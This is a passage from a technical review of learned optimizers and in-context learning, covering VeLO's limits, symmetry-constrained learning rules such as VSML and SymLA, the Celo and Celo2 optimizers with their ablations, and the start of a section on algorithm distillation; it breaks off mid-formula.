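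The baselines in the independent test have the opposite weakness. Rezk and colleagues picked one setting for each optimizer and didn't tune it, which should favour VeLO. VeLO's wins are therefore weaker evidence than its failure to win consistently. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the best default baseline and 77.4% for a baseline with tuned settings. The test also covered only four workloads, so a different choice could have changed the overall result. Metz and colleagues admit that one could make any optimizer look the strongest by choosing the right tasks.

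Counting steps rather than time also favours VeLO, because each of its steps takes longer. None of these comparisons includes the compute used to meta-train VeLO. Rezk and colleagues doubt that VeLO's benefits will justify that compute, and conclude that a fair test invalidates its claimed efficacy. Their tables don't support so strong a conclusion, since VeLO was competitive with the untuned baselines on most measures, but they do refute the claim that VeLO is generally faster than Adam.

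Much of Adam's apparent generality comes from people tuning its step size for each new problem. In Metz and colleagues' results, Adam with a fixed step size of 0.001 did hardly better than VeLO on the worst tasks, with a 5th percentile of 0.09. VeLO has to adapt by itself, and when it does badly on a task, the user can change little except the declared number of steps.

### Why the two tests disagree about the graph workload

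OGBG was VeLO's weakest workload in Metz and colleagues' comparison, yet VeLO had the lowest training loss on it in the table above. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different settings for Adam. Metz and colleagues drew their 20 settings from a range that the benchmark's organisers had narrowed to what worked well in a larger search, so even a middling run had reasonable settings. Rezk and colleagues used one step size, 0.005, for Adam on all four workloads. If that setting is worse on OGBG than most of the 20, VeLO can rank in the middle of one comparison and first in the other even if it performs equally well in both.

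VeLO's lead in the second test was also small. Its training loss was 0.0012 below Adam's, and its spread between runs was about 0.0009. The two teams also used different versions of the benchmark, and no experiment has separated these causes.

Metz and colleagues attribute their result to the absence of graph networks and scientific data from meta-training, but this can't be the whole explanation. In another of their experiments, a graph network learned to predict the energies of crystals, and VeLO reached a lower training loss in 46,000 steps than tuned Adam did in 184,000. On new crystals, VeLO did worse than Adam until they limited the size of the gradients it received. As Rezk and colleagues point out, graph networks consist largely of fully connected layers, which appeared constantly in VeLO's meta-training.

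### New kinds of network

Several of the other tests by Metz and colleagues used new families of tasks that shared structure with the meta-training tasks, and VeLO did well on most of them. It trained NeRF models, which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs, and MLP-Mixers, which classify images using only fully connected layers. On both, it beat optimizers with a tuned step size and roughly matched or beat the 1,000-run NAdamW search. In knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one, VeLO beat the published baseline at every run length. In object detection, it reached a lower training loss than the usual SGD schedule. It also matched a tuned Adam when training a 200-million-parameter transformer to play 46 Atari games from recorded play. It did well on speech recognition too, although meta-training had included no speech data.

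These successes are less surprising given that VeLO receives only gradients, averages of gradients, the loss, the time and the number of dimensions of each tensor. Only the last of these describes the architecture. A network that looks new to a person may produce gradient statistics much like those of networks in meta-training.

VeLO did worse on reinforcement learning. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk. With gradients from PPO, a standard method for training policies, VeLO trained the robot to walk, but it earned considerably less reward than with Adam at default settings. With gradients from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where agents trained with VeLO levelled off at low scores. In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary training, the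 agent's data change as its policy changes, so the loss can rise while the agent improves. This may hurt VeLO, which uses the loss as a sign of progress, though nobody has tested this.

Metz and colleagues also tried to use VeLO to meta-train a new copy of VeLO, but the training quickly diverged. VeLO could train an older, simpler learned optimizer at the same scale. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were out of reach for the time being.

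### Larger models and longer runs

The clearest failures came at the second degree of distance, on familiar families of tasks with a shifted range. Meta-training had included vision transformers, and VeLO matched or beat Adam on the ViT-B versions but fell behind on models with about 300 million and 650 million parameters. The baseline was strong because people had tuned Adam's schedules for these models over more than a year. But a language model with 8 billion parameters was unstable under VeLO and did worse than with Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer, even though nobody had tuned Adafactor's settings and it used a quarter of the data per step. Metz and colleagues put the limit at roughly 500 million parameters, and few of the meta-training tasks were even a twentieth of that size. Moudgil and colleagues later trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters stably, using a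 learned optimizer that took much less compute to meta-train and leaves the step size to the user.

The other limit was the length of the run. VeLO's advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in meta-training, and then turned into a disadvantage. On the crystal task it was far ahead of Adam up to about 150,000 steps, but its runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with worse results than its own shorter runs. VeLO did beat Adam in an outside test that stayed within both limits. *PyLO* (2025) reports that a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps, reached 78.45% accuracy on ImageNet with VeLO and 77.22% with Adam. Another learned optimizer, meta-trained on runs of only 1,000 steps, diverged after 65,000 steps on the same task.

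VeLO also depends on how a run begins, because in meta-training every run started from random weights. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO, the loss jumped immediately. It recovered and ended lower than if Adam had continued, but VeLO did better when it started from scratch. They tried four ways of extending VeLO's own runs on 620 tasks. The best was to keep its internal state and raise the declared number of steps, but even this did worse than a single uninterrupted run 54% of the time. SGD with a constant step size avoids this problem because its rule is the same at every step.

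An optimizer can look sound in short runs and fail in long ones. Suppose it makes a network's weights grow by 0.001% at every step. After 20,000 steps they are 22% larger, which may do no harm. After 200,000 steps they are about seven times as large, and after a million steps about 22,000 times. An outer loop limited to runs of 20,000 steps would do little to remove this growth. Something like this happened when VeLO trained a language model with 100 million parameters. The activations grew until the computer could no longer represent them precisely, and many runs diverged. VeLO's formula multiplies each step by the norm of the weights, so larger weights get larger steps, which may have made the growth worse.

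Metz and colleagues found remedies for several of these failures. A small amount of weight decay stabilised the 100-million-parameter model, but the user then had to choose how much to apply. For long runs, they added up the gradients of several steps and passed VeLO the total. If VeLO updates the weights once every ten steps, a run of 100,000 steps needs only 10,000 updates, which is well inside the range of its meta-training. This workaround doesn't extend that range. Meta-training on runs of up to 200,000 steps instead of 20,000 did extend it, but took a great deal of compute, and VeLO then hit a new limit near 200,000 steps.

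## Weight sharing and symmetry in learned learning rules

Metz and colleagues tried to make VeLO general by meta-training it on a very wide range of tasks. Another approach restricts the form of the learning rule so that meta-training cannot fit it to accidental features of the training tasks. VeLO does this to some extent by running the same small network for every weight in a tensor, so swapping two weights in the tensor also swaps their updates.

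### Swapping two inputs

Suppose that a unit has two inputs, and that the gradient for its two weights is (6, 2). SGD with a step size of 0.1 gives the updates (0.6, 0.2). If we swap the two inputs and their weights, the gradient becomes (2, 6) and the updates become (0.2, 0.6). The output of the rule has swapped in the same way as its input. This property is permutation equivariance:

U(P·G) = P·U(G)

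Here G is the gradient, U is the update rule and P is any reordering. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) also states the condition for other transformations, such as rotations, by replacing P with a general transformation g.

A rule with a step size of 0.1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second is not equivariant. It turns (6, 2) into (0.6, 1.0), but (2, 6) into (0.2, 3.0) instead of (1.0, 0.6). An outer loop might well produce such a rule if the second input needed larger steps in every training task. The rule would do badly on a task with the inputs swapped.

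Backpropagation, the hand-written algorithm that computes gradients in a network, cannot make this mistake. For the connection from unit a to unit b, it gives

change of weight = −α · (activity of a) · (error signal of b)

The formula is the same for every connection. The activity and the error signal are sums over connections, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* that the rule therefore works for any number of inputs and outputs, in any order, as long as the starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution.

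A plain recurrent in-context learner need not treat its inputs symmetrically. Each of its units has a separate trained weight for each input, so meta-training can make it treat each input differently. Kirsch and colleagues describe a two-armed bandit in which the first arm gives much higher rewards than the second in all the training tasks. Meta-training teaches the recurrent learner to pull the first arm from the start, regardless of the rewards it receives. This policy is optimal for the training tasks but fails completely when the second arm is better. A learner that treats the arms symmetrically has to use the rewards to find the better one.

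### A network with small networks for weights

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, gave an in-context learner this symmetry by replacing every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs have the same parameters θ, which meta-training sets. Each LSTM also has its own state, which changes as examples arrive and plays the part of the weight. They called the method variable shared meta learning (VSML). The LSTM between units a and b updates its state by

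h(a,b) ← LSTM( h(a,b), F(a), B(b); θ )

The message F(a) carries the input forwards, and the message B(b) carries feedback backwards. To make the forward message for the next layer, the network adds up signals from all the LSTMs that lead into a unit. To make the backward message, it adds up signals from all the LSTMs that lead out of a unit. These sums correspond to the two in backpropagation, so the order of the inputs again makes no difference. At the output, the network receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its prediction. It still relies on hand-written calculus for this gradient, but not for updating individual weights.

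A single layer from the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to ten classes needs 7,840 LSTMs. Meta-training sets only about 2,400 numbers, while about 257,200 change as the network learns. A plain recurrent network has the opposite proportion, since N units have about N² weights but only N numbers of state. It therefore has plenty of room to store solutions to particular tasks but little memory for learning new ones.

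Kirsch and Schmidhuber first checked that VSML could express backpropagation. They reserved two numbers in each LSTM's state for a weight and a bias, then trained θ so that each LSTM reproduced the outputs, error signals and weight changes of an ordinary network learning MNIST. Afterwards the LSTMs could learn without a separate gradient calculation. They reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST without a hidden layer, and 87% and 76% with one. Gradient descent still did better, perhaps because small copying errors accumulate. This result shows only what the architecture can represent, because the experimenters had chosen the algorithm and supplied its steps as targets, as Liu and colleagues later did in their work on least squares.

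In their main experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber did not specify a learning algorithm. They used evolution strategies to minimise the sum of the prediction losses over 500 MNIST images, which arrived one at a time. The resulting rule learned MNIST faster than Adam when both received each image once. It also learned Fashion-MNIST, while a plain recurrent network with the same meta-training overfitted heavily. The rule did not resemble gradient descent. When each digit was presented twice in a row, it usually classified the second presentation correctly with high confidence, whereas Adam was still making many errors after 20 steps.

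VSML also learned two artificial tasks. One is to learn random labels for 20 random points, and the other is to predict the sign of the sum of a list of random numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber say these tasks share no structure with the other datasets, but both are related to MNIST in the sense used here, because a learner can do well on them by comparing each input with earlier ones. The random points recur, and two nearby lists of numbers usually have sums with the same sign.

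All these problems are small, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber report that learning sometimes stopped improving too early. The method also requires a lot of computation, since running an LSTM with a state of 16 numbers takes on the order of 16², or 256, times as much as the single weight it replaces.

### Shuffled controls

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues adapted VSML to reinforcement learning as SymLA (symmetric learning agent). The observations enter as forward messages, the previous action as a backward message, and every LSTM receives the latest reward. They meta-trained SymLA and a plain recurrent learner separately on each of three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar).

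The two kinds of agent did about equally well with observations and actions in their usual order. Kirsch and colleagues then shuffled the order, so that the pole's angle might arrive in a different position and the action for "left" might now mean "right". SymLA did as well as before, and the recurrent learner failed. SymLA's result follows from its architecture, because the shuffled problem is the same as the original for a symmetric rule. The recurrent learner's failure is more informative because it suggests that the learner had stored which input was the angle and which action was "left". Its good score on the unshuffled problem did not reveal this.

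Even so, SymLA's success on shuffled CartPole does not demonstrate general learning. SymLA could be identifying the task, by working out from experience which input behaves like a pole's angle and then applying a balancing strategy stored in meta-training. Transfer to a different problem is a better test. Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained SymLA in a grid world, where the reward depended on how much closer the agent had moved to a target, and then placed it in CartPole. It improved with experience there, while the recurrent learner did not. The two problems share some structure, though, since both give informative rewards at nearly every step. The transfer also required scrambling the observations with random projections during meta-training, because the grid world's original observations contain only zeros and ones, while CartPole's vary continuously.

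Symmetry is a disadvantage when rewards never change, because the agent must relearn them in every lifetime. In another grid world, a heart was worth +1 and a trap −1. The recurrent learner collected hearts from the first episode because it had stored their value, while SymLA began each new lifetime with a reward near zero and had to learn which object was good. When Kirsch and colleagues exchanged the two rewards, SymLA learned the new values just as it had learned the old ones, but the recurrent learner kept collecting hearts and lost points.

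### Dividing by the curvature

The first section described a rule that estimates the curvature h of f(x) = ½hx² and so works beyond its training range of curvatures from 1 to 2. A symmetry explains why it does. The rule reads the gradient at two points, x₀ and x₁, and computes

h = (g₁ − g₀) / (x₁ − x₀), followed by x₂ = x₁ − g₁/h

Suppose h = 10 and the two points are 1 and 0.9. The gradients are 10 and 9, so the estimate of h is (9 − 10)/(0.9 − 1) = 10, and the next point is 0.9 − 9/10 = 0, which is the minimum. After the two gradient readings, the rule needs one more step to reach the minimum of any one-dimensional quadratic that has one, wherever it lies.

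Multiplying f by any positive constant scales both gradients and the estimate of h by the same factor, which cancels in g₁/h and leaves x₂ unchanged. For a given pair of points, a rule with this symmetry therefore behaves the same on a curvature of 10 as on a curvature of 1, so if it succeeds on one, it succeeds on the other, even if the outer loop never drew a curvature above 2. The outer loss alone could not exclude the variant that clips its estimate, but building in the symmetry does, because that variant lacks it.

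The rule still fails on f(x) = |x|, whose slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. From the points 5 and 4, the two gradients are both 1, so the estimated curvature is 0 and the rule divides by zero. Adding a small constant such as 0.001 to the estimate avoids this but breaks the symmetry and sends x from 4 to −996. If the points lie on opposite sides of zero, the rule returns their midpoint, which need not be the minimum. From 1 and −2, for example, it goes to −0.5. Gradient descent with steadily shrinking steps would handle |x|. The symmetry thus extended the rule from quadratics with curvature between 1 and 2 to all quadratics with a minimum, but not beyond them.

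With many weights, the curvature is a matrix, and estimating it takes more information. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) prove in *GradMetaNet* that some useful curvature information cannot be computed from the gradient averaged over a batch, which is what most optimizers receive. They therefore gave a permutation-equivariant learned optimizer the gradient of each example in the batch. On a CIFAR10 classifier, it reached Adam's best test loss in 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam, compared with 2.32 times for the same learned optimizer without the extra input. On a small language model, the best version was 1.82 times as fast as Adam. The learned optimizers without the extra input also treat reordered neurons alike, so the gain over them came from the added information, not from symmetry.

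### Does generality come from structure or from training?

These experiments suggest an argument that learned rules get whatever generality they have from their built-in structure, not from training. Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained VSML and a plain recurrent network on the same data, and only VSML transferred. SymLA and its recurrent baseline differed in the same way. According to the argument, if the tasks and the outer loop were the same, the architecture must explain the difference, and its designers deserve the credit for the generality.

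The comparison doesn't isolate symmetry, however. VSML also had far fewer trainable parameters and a much larger memory than the recurrent network, and either could have helped. Kirsch and Schmidhuber thought that other ways of limiting the learner might work as well. Symmetry is also not enough without suitable training. SGD with a step size of 2/3 is permutation-equivariant, but it diverges at a curvature of 10. SymLA, which is also symmetric, was meta-trained on bandits with eight arms and did as well on twelve arms as a version trained on twelve. But after meta-training on only two arms, it found a specialised strategy that did poorly on more.

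The strongest argument against requiring built-in symmetry is that training can supply the same invariance. GPICL has no built-in permutation symmetry between its inputs, but after meta-training on randomly projected and relabelled images, it came within one to six percentage points of VSML on the image datasets. So built-in symmetry isn't necessary for this amount of transfer. But GPICL needed thousands of tasks, and Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that built-in structure drastically reduces the number required. They still prefer task augmentation because structure takes effort to design and may exclude good learning algorithms that nobody has thought of.

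Augmentation still depends on a human judgement. Someone who shuffles the labels has already decided that their order should not matter, and VSML's designers built the same judgement into its architecture. The argument is therefore right that the outer loop did not discover this invariance unaided. But it is wrong to conclude that training contributes nothing to generality, because the outer loop found VSML's method of fast association, which nobody had specified.

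### Choosing the wrong symmetry

A constraint helps only if it matches the problem, and work on optimizers since 2025 gives examples of both matches and mismatches. Adam is equivariant under reordering of the coordinates but not under rotation. Its first step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient (3, 4) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam steps along it. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared nine hand-designed optimizers on reconstructing a simple hidden matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The task has a rotation symmetry, and at their best settings, all four rotation-equivariant optimizers had lower average errors than the other five.

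Rotation equivariance alone did not determine how well an optimizer performed. Another rotation-equivariant rule that Singh built did worse than Adam, and one optimizer without the symmetry recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. Singh also cites a finding that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters. This suggests that individual coordinates in transformers carry useful information that a rotation-equivariant optimizer could not exploit.

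The right symmetry can differ even between layers of one network. A language model's embedding table has a row for each word, and the order of the rows is arbitrary, so reordering them should only reorder the optimizer's updates. But a rotation would mix different words together, so the optimizer need not respect that symmetry. Lau and Su designed optimizers by hand to match the symmetries of each type of layer. In trials on several language models, these gave lower validation losses than AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, though the improvement on the smallest model was modest. Lau and Su do not claim that equivariant optimizers always perform better.

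Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, compared a learned optimizer with and without a built-in symmetry. The optimizer is a network that takes in the weights of a partly trained image classifier and outputs better weights in a single pass. The symmetric version is equivariant under rescalings of the weights that leave the classifier's behaviour unchanged. For fully connected classifiers, it raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.4%, while the version without the symmetry reached 35.0%. For convolutional classifiers, which started at 37.9%, the version without the symmetry did better, reaching 51.5% against 50.3%. Kuipers and colleagues prove that a convolutional layer has fewer such rescalings than a fully connected one, and they suggest that the constraint therefore helps less.

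A learned optimizer can also use a symmetry to jump between points that have the same loss. In *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zamir, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let an optimizer do this to look for a steeper gradient. They show that on convex functions the jump resembles part of Newton's method, which is the many-variable version of dividing by the curvature. But on their two-variable test functions, the plain learned optimizer consistently beat the one that could jump. They suggest that a jump that speeds up training on some functions may slow it down on others, and that learning when to jump is itself a hard problem.

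## Celo and Celo2: learned optimizers that transfer after hours of training

VeLO's meta-training had to produce a complete optimizer, including the step size for each layer throughout a run. Later learned optimizers use fixed formulas for part of this and need far less compute to meta-train. The main ones, μLO (2024), Celo (2025) and Celo2 (February 2026), come from researchers at Mila, an institute in Montreal. Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU, while VeLO's took four thousand TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours.

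### Dividing by the width

Learned optimizers often fail on networks wider than those they were meta-trained on. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 128 inputs, each equal to 1, and one step raises every weight by 0.001. The unit's output rises by 0.128. With 1,024 inputs, the same step raises it by 1.024, eight times as much, so an update rule that works in a narrow network can take steps that are too large for a wide one.

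*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) cancelled this effect by dividing the learned update in hidden layers by the number of inputs. It also adjusted the starting weights and the scale of the network's output. Other researchers had already worked out this scheme, called maximal update parametrization, for SGD and Adam. The paper proves that it also works for VeLO's design and for a simpler learned optimizer, provided that weights and inputs become aligned during training, as they are in the example.

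Thérien and colleagues meta-trained their optimizers on fully connected image classifiers, with layers of 128 to 1,024 units and runs of 1,000 steps. Their 35 test tasks included vision transformers and language models. On wide networks, the optimizers did much better than copies meta-trained on the same tasks without the scaling. They also performed better on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as in meta-training, although the proof covers only width. The team reports that they also beat Adam and AdamW, after trying more than 500 settings of each per task. But the team chose those settings on networks 1,024 units wide and ran AdamW without the scaling, so its settings may have been poorly suited to wider networks.

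### Celo: a rule and a schedule

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) simplifies VeLO's design. A small network computes the update for each weight, and an LSTM uses the training loss and the fraction of the run completed to set one step size for the whole network being trained, whereas VeLO's LSTM controls each tensor separately. The researchers meta-trained the update rule first, froze it, and then meta-trained the step-size schedule.

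The meta-training tasks were four image classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 32 units and images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. To vary these tasks, Moudgil and colleagues stored the weights divided by a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000, and multiplied them by τ whenever the network used them. This leaves the network's initial outputs unchanged, but the gradient of each stored weight is τ times as large, and the weight needs a change 1/τ as large. SGD would therefore need a step size 1/τ² as large, which is a million times smaller when τ = 1,000. An update rule that does well across such runs cannot rely on one typical size of weight or gradient.

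The table gives scores on 17 small tasks from VeLO's benchmark, each trained for 2,000 steps. The score for a run is the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by the optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 means the optimizer reached a lower loss than Adam. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the scores.

| Optimizer | Meta-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Celo | 24 GPU hours | 1.20 |
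| Celo with Adam's update rule | 24 GPU hours or less | 1.06 |
| Celo without the learned schedule | 24 GPU hours or less | 0.99 |
| Celo without random rescaling | 24 GPU hours | 1.07 |
| Celo with rule and schedule trained together | 24 GPU hours | 0.89 |
| Smaller version of VeLO's design, with rescaling | 24 GPU hours | 1.01 |
| VeLO as published | 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 |

Moudgil and colleagues say that Celo outperforms VeLO. This is true when VeLO's design is meta-trained for the same 24 hours as Celo. The published VeLO performed much better than Celo, although its meta-training distribution had covered these 17 tasks and Celo's had not. On these tasks, VeLO gained more from scale than Celo did from its simpler structure.

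With a learned schedule for each, Celo's learned rule beat Adam's, 1.20 to 1.06. This advantage disappeared on the larger workloads of the MLCommons benchmark, where Celo was unstable. Adam's rule with Celo's schedule did train those networks, but not as well as tuned hand-designed optimizers.

### Celo2 line by line

For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the learned schedule and left the step size to the user. They blame the learned schedule for Celo's failure at scale. The MLCommons runs point to the update rule instead, since the schedule worked there once it was driving Adam. Celo2 also changes the rule, and for each weight matrix p it computes

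F = features of each weight in p
d = network(F)
d ← orthogonalize(d)
d ← d / rms(d)
p ← p − η·d − η·λ·p

Here rms(d) is the square root of the average squared entry of d, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

For each weight, the features in F are the current gradient, the weight's value, three running averages of the gradient over different time spans, a running average of the squared gradient, and versions of these rescaled by averages over the weight's row and column. Celo2 divides each feature by its rms over the matrix, so multiplying the loss by 100 barely changes the inputs, and the network does not have to learn what counts as a large gradient.

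Celo2's network has two hidden layers of eight units and one output, with a few hundred trained parameters in all. Celo2 applies the same network to every weight of the model being trained, so the network doesn't depend on the model's size or the order of its units. It omits a second output that earlier designs used to set the magnitude of each update.

**Orthogonalization.** The network treats weights one at a time and has no view of the matrix as a whole. Its output can be lopsided, with nearly all of the change along a few directions. Celo2 evens this out with five rounds of a formula that it takes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. After dividing the matrix by its overall size, each round replaces its strength s in a given direction by

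3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

Suppose d has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. After the division these become 1 and 0.01. Over five rounds, the 1 becomes 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and finally 0.70, while the 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The two directions end up equally strong, although one started a hundred times weaker. The learned network still influences which directions the update contains, but it no longer has to balance their strengths.

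**Scaling to unit size.** Dividing by the rms fixes the typical size of an entry at 1, so the update would be the same even if the learned network's output were a thousand times larger. In an unfamiliar model, the network can therefore still produce a step in the wrong direction, but not one that is far too long. The step-size rule from the first section diverged because its steps were too long.

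The user chooses η and λ in the last line, along with a schedule that raises η during a short warm-up and then lowers it to zero along a cosine curve. VeLO had to learn how to set all of these.

In the language models, AdamW updates the embeddings and one-dimensional parameters such as biases, so the learned rule updates only the remaining matrices. The Celo2-base variant uses the learned rule for every parameter and skips orthogonalization.

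### Large models and long runs

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on the same four tiny classifiers as Celo, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. They then used it to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest has roughly half a million times as many weights as one of the classifiers. Celo2 stayed stable on all three, and they report that it outperformed both AdamW and VeLO.

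The ImageNet test was a 50,000-step run of a vision transformer, 25 times as long as the longest run in Celo2's meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, though the test should have favoured VeLO, whose meta-training had included vision transformers, ImageNet and runs of up to 200,000 steps. On three Atari games, with gradients from PPO, Celo2 earned about as much reward as a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO levelled off far below. Those gradients were unlike the ones in meta-training, but the networks that played the games had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

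In this report's terms, these are new families of tasks that share structure with the meta-training tasks. They are much further from meta-training in size, length and network type than VeLO's successful tests were. As with VeLO, every task supplied a gradient.

Celo2 uses more time and memory than Adam. Orthogonalization makes its run time about 1.3 times as long, and Celo2 stores roughly five numbers per parameter, compared with three for Adam.

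### Seven step sizes against a single run

For each task, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes for Celo2 and kept the best. For the language models, they also varied the weight decay. They tried only one configuration of VeLO, which sets its own step sizes.

AdamW got at least as much tuning as Celo2, so tuning doesn't explain the gap between them. For the language models, AdamW's settings started from the results of larger, earlier searches, such as one over 13 step sizes for the 30-million-parameter model.

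Part of Celo2's lead over VeLO must come from tuning, since VeLO has to set its step size itself. Celo2's best step size was 0.000464 on the smallest language model, 0.0002 on the middle one and 0.00002 on the largest, a 23-fold range. Any single preset value would have been too large or too small by a factor of at least nearly five for one of the models.

Metz and colleagues had already seen VeLO fail on models smaller than the 1.3-billion-parameter one, so its loss there is no surprise. The vision transformer result is more informative because that model is within VeLO's limits. Moudgil and colleagues ran VeLO only in its self-tuning mode. Multiplying its updates by a constant and searching over seven values of that constant would show how much of the gap is due to tuning. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing an optimizer, but VeLO was promised as an optimizer that needs no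 tuning, and Celo2 does need it.

### What the ablations say

Moudgil and colleagues tested which parts of Celo2-base matter by changing one at a time and training the 30-million-parameter language model with each version at its best step size. Lower validation loss is better.

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| Sixteen hidden units per layer instead of eight | 3.857 |
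| Additional output for the magnitude of each update | 3.900 |
| No scaling to unit size | 3.961 |
| Scaling to unit size added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Random rescaling mattered by far the most. It changes the meta-training tasks, not the architecture, so the gap between 3.812 and 4.417 comes from what the small network learned. Scaling the output to unit size helped only if meta-training included it, and adding it afterwards made the loss slightly worse. The effects of structure and training therefore cannot be neatly separated here. On the 124-million-parameter model, orthogonalization and AdamW for one-dimensional parameters each lowered the loss further, with larger gains when meta-training had included them.

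The table also weakens the claim that language modelling was wholly outside Celo2's training. The outer loop never trained a language model, but Celo2's designers chose eight hidden units and a decay rate of 0.95 for the squared gradients because those values worked best on a language model.

### How much does the learned part do?

The cleanest test of Celo2's learned part is a comparison with Muon on the 124-million-parameter model. Muon orthogonalizes momentum, a running average of the gradient given by a one-line formula, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its small learned network. Moudgil and colleagues matched the rest of the update, including the use of Adam for the other parameters and a factor of 0.2 on the hidden layers. Celo2 finished with a validation loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. Without the factor of 0.2, Celo2 finished at 3.3679, behind Muon. Both versions of Celo2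 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but the difference at the end was negligible, so the network was about as good as momentum on this task.

Huang and colleagues tested Celo2 again in July 2026. They also work at Mila, and their paper shares an author with both Celo papers, so this is not an independent replication. They tried seven step sizes for AdamW and for each learned optimizer, chose the strength of data augmentation separately for each method, and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. ELO is their new meta-training method, and the plain learned network uses neither orthogonalization nor scaling to unit size.

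| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Plain learned network | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Plain learned network with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

Celo2 tied with AdamW on the ResNet, an older convolutional design, and beat AdamW by almost two points on the vision transformer. The image tests did not include Muon, so the gain could come from orthogonalization alone.

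The 44 points between Celo2 and the plain network on the vision transformer look like strong evidence that structure did the work. But ELO closed nearly all of that gap and left the plain network's structure as it was. It starts most meta-training runs from a saved state late in an earlier run, so the learner gets practice where long runs go wrong. It also begins by having the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one, and gradually replaces that goal with the task's own loss:

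outer loss = (1 − α) · (difference from the expert's update) + α · (training loss)

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. Restarting late without the imitation made meta-training unstable. The best expert was Adam for the plain network and Muon for Celo2. Celo2 has the matrix operations needed to imitate Muon.

A learned optimizer meta-trained with little compute can transfer without Celo2's built-in formulas, but its designers then supply the same kind of knowledge through a teacher, much as Kirsch and colleagues supplied a symmetry to GPICL by shuffling labels. None of these experiments shows meta-training with little compute finding a widely applicable update rule without built-in formulas or a teacher. More compute may still help. Celo improved steadily when its meta-training runs grew from 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues consider larger meta-training crucial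 for broader transfer.

The advantage of the learned part seems to shrink as models grow. With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Muon had the lowest loss of all the optimizers tested. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimizers generalize across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest adding the width scaling from μLO.

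## Algorithm distillation and reinforcement learning in context

An agent that learns by trial and error has to decide what to try as well as what to conclude from the result. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network that could do both with its weights frozen. At each step the network received the observation, its previous action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode, and it kept its internal state from one episode of a task to the next. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly encourages exploration, because an agent that finds the rewards early collects more of them in later episodes.

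On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network collected an average reward of 83.5. The Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is close to optimal for such problems, collected 82.8, and random pulling collected 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched that method. The architecture could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it, so imitating a good learner seemed an easier way to produce one.

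### Copying a learner's whole history

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built a method on imitation. They ran a hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, separately on each of many tasks. They saved every learning history in full, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the action that the source agent took at each point of a history, by minimising

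L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ( aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ )

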